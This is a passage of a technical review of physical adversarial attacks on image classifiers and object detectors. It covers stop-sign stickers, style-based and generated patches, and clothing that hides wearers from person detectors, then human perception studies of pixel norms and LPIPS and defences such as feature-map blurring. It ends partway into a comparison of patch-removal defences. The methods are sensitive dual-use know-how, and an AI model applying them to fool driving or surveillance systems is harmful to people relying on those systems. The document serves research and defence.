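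The stickers did worst when the sign was partly out of view, presumably because one of them was out of frame. The attacks also failed in poor light, at long range and at sharp angles, when the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering.

In a preliminary test, Eykholt and colleagues stuck patches on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs there in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Brown and colleagues had similarly expected a detector to report a toaster where the toaster patch was and still label the rest of the scene correctly.

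### A weak L2 penalty and a red sign

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly and kept an L2 penalty. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. It first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one, and a single sign can lie in several overlapping regions of different sizes. ShapeShifter averages the classification loss over all the proposed regions, and then over random views and backgrounds:

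minimise E[(1/m) · Σᵢ J(f(region i), t)] + c · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here m is the number of regions, x is the ordinary sign, x′ is the altered one and c sets how heavily the change is penalized. The rule the detector uses to discard overlapping regions has no gradient, so at each step the researchers ran the first stage and then treated the surviving regions as fixed.

They found c hard to choose. A perturbation robust enough to print needed such a small c that people had trouble recognising the result as a stop sign. Because the L2 norm had failed to keep the sign recognisable, they used a mask to change only the red area and leave the white letters alone. They reasoned that people notice colour changes more on light surfaces.

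They also printed two versions of each sign, one made with a weaker penalty and one with a stronger penalty, and photographed them from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the target class had the highest confidence.

| Attack | Measure | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as a person | Target class | 87% | 13% |
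| Stop sign as a sports ball | Target class | 40% | 27% |
| Untargeted | Any failure to detect a stop sign | 73% | 53% |

Doubling the penalty nearly eliminated the "person" attack, which is some of the clearest physical evidence that a smaller norm makes an attack less successful. But the researchers printed the two versions on different machines to save time, so the printers could explain part of the difference.

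On the road they tested only the weaker-penalty signs. They drove towards each one with an ordinary stop sign beside it, which the detector found in every frame. The detector recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in one frame of 405, reported a person in 190 and found nothing in the other 214. It never recognised either of the other two as a stop sign, in 445 frames of one and 367 of the other. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had left open whether anyone could make a sign that fools a detector in most views.

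The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Each of the seven tested detected a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign. Chen and colleagues call the perturbations overt and think a trained person might guess their purpose.

### Borrowing a style

If a pattern has to be visible, the attacker can ask for one that belongs where it is. Duan and colleagues replaced the norm with three terms from neural style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the manner of another:

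minimise L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_attack

λ multiplies the attack loss here, so raising it makes the attack stronger and the disguise weaker. L_smooth is a version of total variation. L_content compares the altered image with the original through the deeper layers of a second network, which respond to objects more than to single pixels, and the attacker can leave it out when the altered region shows nothing in particular.

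L_style compares the altered region with a reference picture, for example of rust or snow. The second network turns each image into many channels, each mapping where some feature occurs. For every pair of channels, the program multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the products. The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where.

An invented strip has four positions and two channels, one for brown and one for rough texture. Rust on the left half gives (1, 1, 0, 0) in both channels, so the sums of channel products are all 2. Moving the rust to the right half gives (0, 0, 1, 1) in both. All eight feature values change, but the sums stay the same, so the style loss is zero. If only the roughness moves to the right, four values change, but brown and rough no longer coincide, so their joint sum falls from 2 to 0 and the squared style loss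 is 8. The first change is still the larger one when measured by an L2 norm on the features.

The optimiser can therefore put the rust wherever it harms the classifier most. For printed attacks, the team also optimised against the worst of the sampled views instead of the average. In the earlier two-view example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) raised the average score equally, but this rule selects (1, 1) because (2, 0) has no effect in the second view.

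### Unseen and ignored

Duan and colleagues compared three targeted attacks on the same 150 digital photographs: their own, an adversarial patch, and projected gradient descent (PGD) with an L∞ bound of 16 levels. PGD is a close relative of the basic iterative method. They then showed the successful images one at a time to 130 people recruited online, who made 1,953 judgements in all of whether an image was natural and realistic.

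| Attack | Successful images out of 150 | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 16 | 132 (88%) | 77.3% |
| Style-based | 122 (81%) | 80.7% |
| Patch | 101 (67%) | 19.0% |

The disguised, style-based attack succeeded more often than the unconstrained patch, but it could alter the whole main object, whereas the patch covered only a circle inside it. The comparison therefore does not show whether the disguise itself lowered the success rate.

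The first two attacks scored only 3.4 points apart, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each score. People presumably passed most of the PGD images because they saw no change. The style-based changes had no size limit, but people passed those images because the changes looked as if they belonged. A viewer with the original alongside would probably notice the style-based changes at once.

The two kinds of concealment also perform differently when printed. The researchers printed the attacks in several scenes and photographed them from various angles and distances. In one scene PGD needed a bound of 128 levels, half the full range, which made the perturbation visible. In another it failed even at that bound. A pattern that people see and ignore can be as strong as printing requires, but whether they ignore it depends on their expectations, which vary from person to person and place to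 place.

Nobody rated the printed versions, and the team shows successful examples of them but gives no success rate. The online study also included no unaltered photographs, so it is unclear whether 80.7% is close to what they would have scored.

### Patches from an image generator

The style loss adds a penalty for looking wrong. A second approach allows only patches that an image generator can produce. The generator G is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make pictures that another cannot tell from real ones. It turns a short list of numbers z into an image. As *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) explains, Hu and colleagues introduced this in 2021 for attacks on detectors. They keep the trained generator fixed and search over z instead of over the pixels:

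minimise E[J(f(A(G(z), x)))]

Here J is the detector's confidence in the object that the attacker wants to hide, and A places the patch in image x. No term measures the size of the change, but the patch must be an image that G can produce. If z has, say, 128 numbers and the patch has 30,000 pixel values, the search can move in only 128 independent directions at any point, and the patches it finds resemble the generator's training images.

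*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a search that starts from random noise, z, generates a patch, adds it to a training image, runs the detector and uses the gradient to adjust z. Hu and colleagues tried six patch sizes and also tested printed patches. The same paper describes an attack whose generator was trained on pictures of flowers. On the same images, its flower-like patches succeeded up to three times as often as an earlier patch attack.

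*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) takes this approach but supplements the generator with two terms added to the detection loss, one for total variation and one that favours pictures an image classifier scores as realistic. It searches without gradients, by trying random variations of z and moving towards the better ones. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in steps. It reports competitive attack performance and better naturalness scores.

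### Clothing tiles and the price of looking natural

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector, gives the clearest figures on how much disguising a pattern weakens the attack. The paper's own design is a camouflage pattern of small square tiles in a fixed set of colours. The optimiser adjusts the shapes inside each tile and chooses a tile for each cell of a grid. A tile is either chosen or not, so the choice has no gradient. The program therefore draws the picture with the chosen tile but computes the gradient as if it had blended all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

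Three terms in the objective replace the norm and keep the pattern coherent. One rewards neighbouring tiles whose edges match, another penalises colour jumps across the seams, and the third discourages using the same few tiles everywhere. The researchers rendered the clothing on a simulated person from many angles and distances under varying light, and used the detector YOLOv5 to compare it with earlier patterns. They tested each earlier patch twice, at its original size and repeated across the whole outfit. The table gives the attack success rates in simulation.

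| Pattern | Original size | Covering the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Hu and colleagues' generated patch (2021) | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage pattern (2023) | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5% |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8% |

Repeating a pattern over the clothing raised its success rate by 25 to 58 percentage points, so much of the apparent difference between methods in this field may come from how much area the pattern covers. With equal coverage, the two earlier natural-looking patterns reached 66.7% and 73.6%, while AdvTexture and T-SEA, which were not designed to look natural, reached about 95 to 97%. Making the earlier patterns look natural seems to have lowered their success rates by some 20 to 30 points, but AdvTiles shows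 no such loss.

AdvPatch is a poor stand-in for an unconstrained patch here, since at its original size it did no better than random camouflage. The comparison may also favour AdvTiles, because the test images come from the same renderer and human model that its optimiser used. Even so, AdvTiles weakened with distance, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9. In a test with real clothing, Wang and colleagues report success above 90% at most viewing angles, but they did not ask anyone whether the clothes looked natural.

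### A ring around the sign

*The Outline of Deception* approaches the problem through position. Its authors reason that drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle of a traffic sign, so they confine the perturbation to a thin ring along the edge. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. A generator network fills it in, under this objective:

minimise L_attack + λ₁ · L_colour + g · λ₂ · L_texture

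Part of the colour term penalises the LAB distance between the ring's average colour and that of its surroundings, but only above 12. The texture term compares Gram matrices and the strength of fine and coarse detail, and includes total variation. The factor g stays near zero until the colours roughly match, on the theory that people do not notice texture while the colour is obviously wrong.

The threshold is loose, since a difference of 10 or more is clearly noticeable on the scale the paper cites. Comparing average colours also misses patterns. A ring of light and dark stripes may have the same mean colour as a plain grey one, and only the texture term would penalise the stripes.

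The best success rates in digital tests on four sign classifiers were between 80% and 92%. On one classifier, the ring also beat a patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, but that patch covered only 3.5% of the image, and the authors found that a wider ring works better. They then printed the examples that had transferred best and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The success rate was 78.3% on the model used to compute them and 43% to 52% on the other three.

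This study also had no human viewers judge concealment. It used image metrics, and on one of these, SSIM (a measure of structural similarity), the images with the ordinary square patch scored closer to the originals than those with the ring.

### Ratings by 126 people

Claims that an attack looks natural often go untested. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 described as natural or stealthy in their papers. Eleven of those 20 papers included no experiment to support the description. Five used human subjects, but their procedures differed greatly and often didn't include ordinary images for comparison.

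The team therefore rated several attacks under the same conditions. In a driving simulator, they produced pictures of a car unaltered, with a harmless paint design, and with each of five published attacks, including Duan and colleagues' style-based method. They varied the background, light, distance and two viewing angles, which gave 384 pictures for each of the seven finishes and 2,688 in all. The 126 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, viewed 320 pictures each for 2.5 seconds per picture while a device tracked their gaze, then rated each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. Each picture received 15 ratings on average.

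The unaltered car scored 3.93, short of 5 perhaps because the pictures were visibly simulated. The most natural of the five attacks scored 2.77. The style-based method scored lower still, although it had done very well in Duan and colleagues' own study. The two results are compatible because in the earlier study the style came from another photograph of the same kind of object, while here the car carried a cartoon character and the raters also saw unaltered cars.

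The choice of disguise made a small difference. Replacing the picture hidden in the pattern with the one that raters found most natural, a cat, improved the naturalness scores of three attacks by 5 to 8%. Viewing conditions changed the scores more, by up to 35%, and the attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. One attack scored higher than the style-based method overall but lower at 10 metres and from certain angles, so a study with a single viewpoint can favour either.

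Li and colleagues also collected ratings for 504 real photographs, and found that standard image metrics followed people's judgements only weakly in both sets.

The gaze recordings come closer than the ratings to measuring whether people overlook a pattern. Participants rated attacks as less natural when their gaze stayed on the car or concentrated in one place. One of the five attacks was designed to escape human attention, but participants' gaze did not differ detectably between it and the other four.

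## From 2018: experiments on whether norms predict what people notice

Attackers who keep a norm small generally assume that a smaller norm means a less noticeable change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used a pixel norm in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norm matches human perception. From 2018 on, several groups tested the assumption by showing people images on a screen.

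*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, three members of the spectacle-frame team, splits the assumption into two claims about attacks that accept any altered image within a distance ε of the original. The first is that this limit is sufficient, meaning that every image within it looks like the original to a person. The second is that the limit is necessary, meaning that every image that looks like the original falls within it. If the limit is not sufficient, the attack may produce changes that anyone can see. If it is not necessary, the attacker will miss some changes that nobody would notice, and a defender who trains a model only on perturbations within the limit will be unprepared for them.

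### A large norm without a visible change

In a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image of black and white vertical stripes, each ten pixels wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel flips one column in ten between black and white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the change has L0 and L1 norms of 1,000, an L2 norm of about 32 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, yet a viewer would hardly notice it. A haze that moves every pixel up or down by 0.05 has smaller L1, L2 and L∞ norms (500, 5 and 0.05), but it would be easier to see on plain stripes.

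Photographs can also look similar to people when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, in which slightly rotating and shifting a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 norm was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87.

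Small changes in camera position can distort measurements of a printed perturbation made from photographs. Two photographs of the same clean sign, taken from slightly different positions, can differ by a larger norm than photographs of the clean and altered signs taken from the same position.

### A small norm with a visible change

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site. Each labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw adversarial examples made to fool only a model, and the rest saw images altered to mislead people as well. Nobody saw both an original and its altered version. If two groups label an image and its altered version differently, the two versions must look different.

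The team made the ordinary adversarial digits with a published L0 attack, and one member edited the misleading ones by hand. For the photographs, they steered an algorithm towards high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original in one set and low SSIM in the other, under the same norm limit. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label.

| Norm | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the model | Made to mislead people too |
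|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column is a worst case, in which a few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another. Ordinary attacks aren't designed to find such strokes. Sharif and colleagues stress that their results show only that the norm limit allows visible adversarial examples, not that published ones are visible.

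The limits were also fairly loose. An L2 norm of 6 over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of about 28 of the 255 levels, and an L∞ bound of 0.1 allows each value to change by up to about 25. Both are well above the 16-level maximum that Kurakin and colleagues used. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might be enough, but add that attacks might then find no adversarial examples.

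Sharif and colleagues call the examples in the middle column imperceptible, but the test can't show that nobody would notice the change, because a person can correctly name a horse in a visibly noisy picture. The test can only prove that two images look different.

### The point at which people begin to notice

To measure noticing directly, Sen and colleagues had 68 crowd workers start from an unaltered photograph and press a key to strengthen a pattern step by step until they could just see a change. They kept the data of the 42 who passed every attention check. The photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, showed a panda, a macaw and a cat.

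In most of the patterns, each step moved every affected value one level towards the middle of the range. If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its Lp norm is a · s^(1/p). Two patterns that change the same number of values by the same a therefore have equal norms for every p. If people judged by any pixel norm, they would begin to notice both patterns at the same a.

| Photograph | Pattern | Values changed | Median change when first noticed, in levels |
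|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values at scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values at scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours at scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 |

People noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than the same number of scattered changes. They also noticed changes to all three colours of a pixel sooner than changes to red alone. No choice of p can explain either result. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues more generally that pixel norms treat all pixels alike, although edges and salient regions matter more to people.

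In the last pair, the less noticeable pattern is larger under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda. If so, using a mask to confine a perturbation to a sticker could make it easier to notice, because a sticker also has a border.

They also tested perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. On the panda image, the median L1 norm when people first noticed one was 1,068,581, or about 4 levels per value. The whole-image pattern also changes every value by the same amount, but people did not notice it until the change reached 9.5 levels. That pattern mostly lowers the contrast, whereas the fast gradient sign method produces fine noise, and pixel norms don't measure this difference in smoothness.

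Three alternatives to pixel norms also had no constant value at the point where people noticed the change: SSIM, the earth mover's distance (the least total movement needed to turn one image's histogram of pixel values into the other's), and the distance between the two images' features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. For the macaw image, the feature distance at that point was 1.8 for scattered red changes and 13.6 for a PGD attack. The gap may be partly due to the choice of network, since the PGD attack was computed against Inception v3 itself.

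Of all the measures they tried, the L3 norm varied least between patterns, though it still varied a good deal. Few attacks use it.

### Ratings with the original alongside

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) judged norms more harshly than their own results support. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 adversarial examples. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each example next to its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with fifteen image metrics and three norms.

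The table gives some of the results. The linear correlation is calculated after fitting a curve between each measure and the ratings. The rank correlation depends only on how a measure orders the images.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
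| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. This is fair for L∞, but by rank correlation L2 did better than 13 of the 15 metrics and tied with PSNR. They tied because, for images of equal size, PSNR is a logarithmic function of the L2 norm, so both rank the images in the same order.

The good result for L2 is compatible with Sen and colleagues' findings because the two studies used different kinds of pattern. All six of Fezza and colleagues' attacks follow a model's gradient over the whole image, and their strengths ranged from invisible to severe, so ratings will mostly follow the overall amount of change, which L2 measures well. Sen and colleagues deliberately varied the shape and colour of the change, which L2 does not measure. L∞ probably did poorly because some of the six methods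 change every value by nearly the maximum while others change most values far less, so two images with the same L∞ can differ greatly in total change.

L2 is therefore a reasonable way to compare the visibility of two versions of the same attack on the same image, but a poor way to compare a haze over the whole image with a sticker.

### How LPIPS is computed

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the channel values that two images produce at each position of a neural network layer's grid. Duan and colleagues' style loss also uses channel values but discards their positions.

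The computation has four steps.

1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of channel values to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that a layer does not count for more because it has more positions.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) for each image and take the Euclidean distance:

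d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

LPIPS is therefore still an L2 norm, but of the change in features rather than pixels. The original version also scales each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits these weights.

Suppose a layer has a two-by-two grid and two channels, with values (3, 4) at one position. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image produces (6, 8) at that position and the other three stay the same, the distance is zero, because the response is stronger but the ratio between the channels is unchanged. If it produces (4, 3) instead, the scaled values are (0.8, 0.6) and the difference has length √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28. Dividing by √4 gives a distance of 0.14. If all four positions change this way, the distance is 0.28.

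An attacker can use this distance in place of a norm because it has a gradient. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks solves:

maximise J(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

J is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the bound, and the attack multiplies λ by ten whenever the result lands outside it. This is the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA). The other attack, perceptual PGD (PPGD), takes small steps and moves the image back inside the bound after each one.

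Under L2, the best small step follows the gradient g of the classifier's loss. Under LPIPS, which PPGD uses, it is proportional to (KᵀK)⁻¹g, where K is the matrix of rates at which the features φ change with each pixel value. This step is largest in directions that raise the loss but barely change the features.

### What a correlation of 0.94 covers

Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and asked whether the images were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of original and adversarial photographs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Workers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is roughly the false-alarm rate.

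LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, correlated with noticing at r = 0.94, better than L2 or SSIM. But each data point was an average over all the pairs for one attack at one strength. The correlation shows that LPIPS predicts well which attacks people will notice more often, and is much weaker evidence about whether they will notice the change in a particular image.

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) compared LPIPS with crowd workers on a matching task, using images reconstructed from a network's features. The paper calls LPIPS a reliable proxy because it ranked the networks similarly to the workers. But the scores themselves could differ widely. For one network, the workers' score was 38.8% and the LPIPS score was 4.0%.

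### Norms at equal attack strength

Unlike most studies, Laidlaw and colleagues' study also lets readers compare norms at similar attack success rates. The table gives the share of pairs that workers called different and the attack success rate. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Bound | Noticed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2 | 7% | 30.4% |
| L∞ | 4 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L∞ | 8 | 39% | 55.7% |
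| L2 | 600 | 8% | 40.6% |
| L2 | 1,200 | 12% | 59.0% |
| L2 | 2,400 | 51% | 88.5% |
| PPGD (LPIPS) | 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA (LPIPS) | 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

At a success rate of 55 to 60%, workers noticed the L∞ perturbations about three times as often as the L2 ones. At 40 to 45%, the gap was only three points, which could be due to chance.

The success rates come from different models, because the team tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist that attack. The team also tested several attacks on the same models, using bounds that people noticed about equally often (4 for L∞ and 1,200 for L2). One of these models was trained to resist perturbations within an LPIPS bound, so its training favoured neither norm. It classified 45.0% of images correctly under the L∞ attack and 37.7% under the L2 attack. The L2 attack also reduced accuracy at least as much as the L∞ attack on the other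 eight models. So in digital images, an L2 attack seems to cause more errors than an L∞ attack that people are equally likely to notice. A likely reason is that L∞ attacks change insensitive pixels as much as sensitive ones.

The study also supports the argument that small norms are unnecessary. Another of its attacks moves pixels slightly out of place, much like the shifted stripes. Workers noticed this attack at its weakest setting in 8% of pairs, about as often as they noticed the weakest L2 attack.

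These findings do not cover L0. Sharif and colleagues tested L0 on digits, which they did not use to test the other norms. Sen and colleagues found that many people missed a 128-level change to a single red value, but that change was not an attack, and an L0 attack on a photograph usually needs to change hundreds of pixels.

For L1, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* offers indirect evidence. In some ImageNet tests, attacks that spread the change over more pixels had lower distances on LPIPS and on DISTS, another learned distance, than attacks that concentrated it. The study did not test human viewers, and it claims only lower measured distortion, not that people would fail to see the change.

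### The case for keeping norms

An attack may need to measure how far an image has changed thousands of times. A norm takes almost no time to compute, but LPIPS requires running a neural network each time, and asking a person each time is impractical. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) included people in the search by having them pick the candidates that looked closest to the original instead of scoring each one. This took only around ten questions per image, but it still requires a person for every image.

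Norms also make results comparable. An L∞ bound of 8 levels means the same in every paper that states its pixel scale, whereas an LPIPS bound depends on the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with AlexNet were about twice as large as those computed with another classifier, ResNet-50.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a different justification that does not require a norm to model perception. To count mistakes, a researcher needs to know that the altered image still has its original label. Goodfellow argues that L∞ is the best norm for this, at least on handwritten digits. In his example, a real 7 and a real 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2, and a noisy copy of a digit can be farther than that from the original. The same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart in L∞, so a moderate L∞ bound allows plenty of noise without allowing one digit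 to become the other. The argument does not carry over well to small photographs, where Sharif and colleagues' participants correctly named only 36% of the misleading images under an L∞ bound of 0.1.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already called L∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since what people see also depends on how many pixels change. This hardly matters if the bound is small enough. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, workers called 7% of pairs different at an L∞ bound of 2 levels, compared with 4.1% when the images were identical. Because no pixel value can change by more than 2 levels, such a bound also limits the L1 and L2 norms, but it doesn't limit L0, since every pixel may change. The bound is a sensible guarantee for a digital file, but it greatly weakens printed attacks. Printing and photography destroyed between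 half and nine tenths of Kurakin and colleagues' attacks at that bound.

An optimiser can exploit learned distances. The step (KᵀK)⁻¹g favours changes that the distance network underrates, and people do not necessarily underrate them too. At the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, workers noticed 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA ones. This difference does not prove exploitation, because LPA may simply have come closer to the bound. A correlation measured on existing attacks may therefore weaken once attackers optimise against the measure. The same is true of SSIM, which Sharif and colleagues found to be 0.95 for two portraits with different people's faces, and 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of it.

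### A printed object with no original beside it

Fezza and colleagues showed participants the original next to the altered image, Laidlaw and colleagues showed it a moment before, and Sen and colleagues let participants return to it by pressing a key. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original. Without it, a uniform loss of contrast that would be obvious in a comparison may pass for a faded sign, while coloured speckle on a plain red sign still looks wrong. Taking away the original should therefore help the attacker most when the change resembles ordinary wear.

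Sharif and colleagues' participants had no original to compare with, but they were asked to name the object, not to judge whether anyone had altered it. For attacks that rely on looking innocent, Sharif and colleagues suggest testing whether observers can reliably tell altered objects from ordinary ones. Such a test needs ordinary objects with dirt and graffiti, because people will find some of those suspicious too. Li and colleagues came closer to this by having people rate both painted and unaltered cars, though the raters knew they were judging naturalness.

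People in these experiments were also looking for something, which a passer-by usually is not. Any one passer-by should therefore be less likely to notice a printed attack than the screen tests suggest. But a sign on a street has many viewers. If each has a 2% chance of noticing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of 200 notices is 98%. Whether that matters depends on whether the person who notices acts on it.

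Distance also affects what people notice, though it doesn't change the norm of the printed design. Participants in the screen tests did not move around. The pixels of the 2017 road-sign posters were about an inch wide. From 5 feet, an inch covers nearly one degree of a person's view, so the pattern is easy to see. From 250 feet, where the drive-by tests began, it covers about a fiftieth of a degree, near the limit of normal eyesight, and neighbouring colours begin to blend.

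Finally, most of the perturbations shown on screens were far weaker than those used on streets. The largest L∞ bound in Laidlaw and colleagues' study was 8 levels, and workers already noticed 39% of those pairs. The stickers on road signs used nearly the full range of 255 levels. Laidlaw and colleagues also place patches outside the set of changes that their distance is meant to describe. The correlation of 0.94 therefore gives little reason to expect that LPIPS, or any norm, would predict which of two stickers a pedestrian is more likely to notice.

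## From 2018: automatic detection of physical perturbations and defences against them

A program that checks an image for tampering without an original for comparison has to rely on traces in the recorded pixels or in the model's response to them. A strong change in one place leaves more of these traces than a faint change spread over the whole image. Some defences only flag a suspicious image, while others try to recover the correct label. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) point out in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that even perfect flagging does not settle what a system should do with the flagged image.

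### Traces in the pixels and in the output

The simplest trace of a perturbation is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an early defence, LGS (2019), that finds regions with unusually intense pixel variation and smooths them. The invented strips below show which patterns such a defence can and cannot tell apart. The last column gives each strip's total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

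| Strip | Pixel values | Summed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Speckled patch | 20, 230, 40, 210, 60 | 720 |
| Haze of 4 levels on plain grey | 104, 96, 104, 96, 104 | 32 |
| Smooth rust-coloured patch | 180, 175, 170, 172, 178 | 18 |
| Leaves | 60, 130, 70, 150, 90 | 270 |
| Lettering on a sign | 200, 200, 30, 30, 200 | 340 |

A threshold of 300 catches the speckled patch but also falsely flags the lettering. Raising the threshold to 400 removes the false alarm but lets perturbations with higher scores go undetected. No threshold catches the haze or the smooth patch without also flagging the leaves. The total variation penalty that attackers adopted to suit printers and cameras therefore also weakens this trace.

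Another trace of a patch is that it can determine the label almost alone, so covering it changes the label. In the four-pixel example at the start, covering the first pixel removes all 8 points of the L1 solution but only 4 of the L∞ solution's 8 points. In a full-size image, a mask over 2% of the pixels would remove roughly 2% of the effect of an even haze, and the label would probably stay wrong.

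### Smoothing the first layer

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) defended a small road-sign classifier of the kind that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. They first compared the spatial frequencies in a clean stop sign and a stickered one, and saw no clear difference. This is plausible because the stickers were black and white rectangles, whose edges resemble those of the sign's letters. They did find a difference in the feature maps from the network's first layer, which had sharp spikes where the stickers were. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one small filter responds at each position in the image.

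Averaging each value with its neighbours flattens a spike. If a row of a feature map reads (1, 1, 10, 1, 1), a three-value average cuts the peak from 10 to 4, while a row that changes gradually stays nearly the same. The researchers designed stickers to fool the undefended network, then tested them on versions with filters. The stickers succeeded on 90% of images without a filter, on 67.5% after a five-by-five blur of the image, and on 17.5% after the same blur of the feature maps. But blurring the feature maps also lowered accuracy on stop signs without stickers from 100% to 87.5%.

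To recover some of this accuracy, Raju and Lipasti trained the network to produce smooth maps by itself:

minimise J(f(x), y) + α · (average total variation of the first-layer feature maps)

They also tried a filter with learned weights and a penalty on the high-frequency part of the maps. The table shows the results for the target class most favourable to the attacker. Both attacks use the defended network's gradients, but only the adapted one changes its objective to account for the defence.

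| Defence | Accuracy on clean signs | Standard attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | – |
| Learned five-by-five filter | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| High-frequency penalty | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation penalty | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |

The high-frequency penalty looked like the best defence until the attack was adapted to it. The total variation penalty remained effective, though the test used only 40 stop-sign images with simulated stickers.

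The adapted attack got past the learned filter by restricting the sticker to gradual colour changes. The perturbation's average L2 norm, relative to the image, rose from 0.19 to 0.54, so a smaller norm does not explain why it was harder to stop.

None of these defences helped against a faint change to the whole image. A PGD attack with an L∞ bound of 8 levels succeeded every time against every variant. Raju and Lipasti had expected this, because their method assumes that the perturbation is confined to one place and differs from its surroundings.

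### Finding a patch and removing it

In a locate-and-remove defence, one program marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, another fills them in, and the original model processes the repaired image. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences for object detectors, along with two certified ones. Some use an extra model that outlines regions of an image (PAD) or draws boxes around patches (NAPGuard), and others use a generative model to find regions that differ from ordinary images (NutNet).

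The team made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors and pasted the patches into photographs to produce 94,000 images. They measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there.
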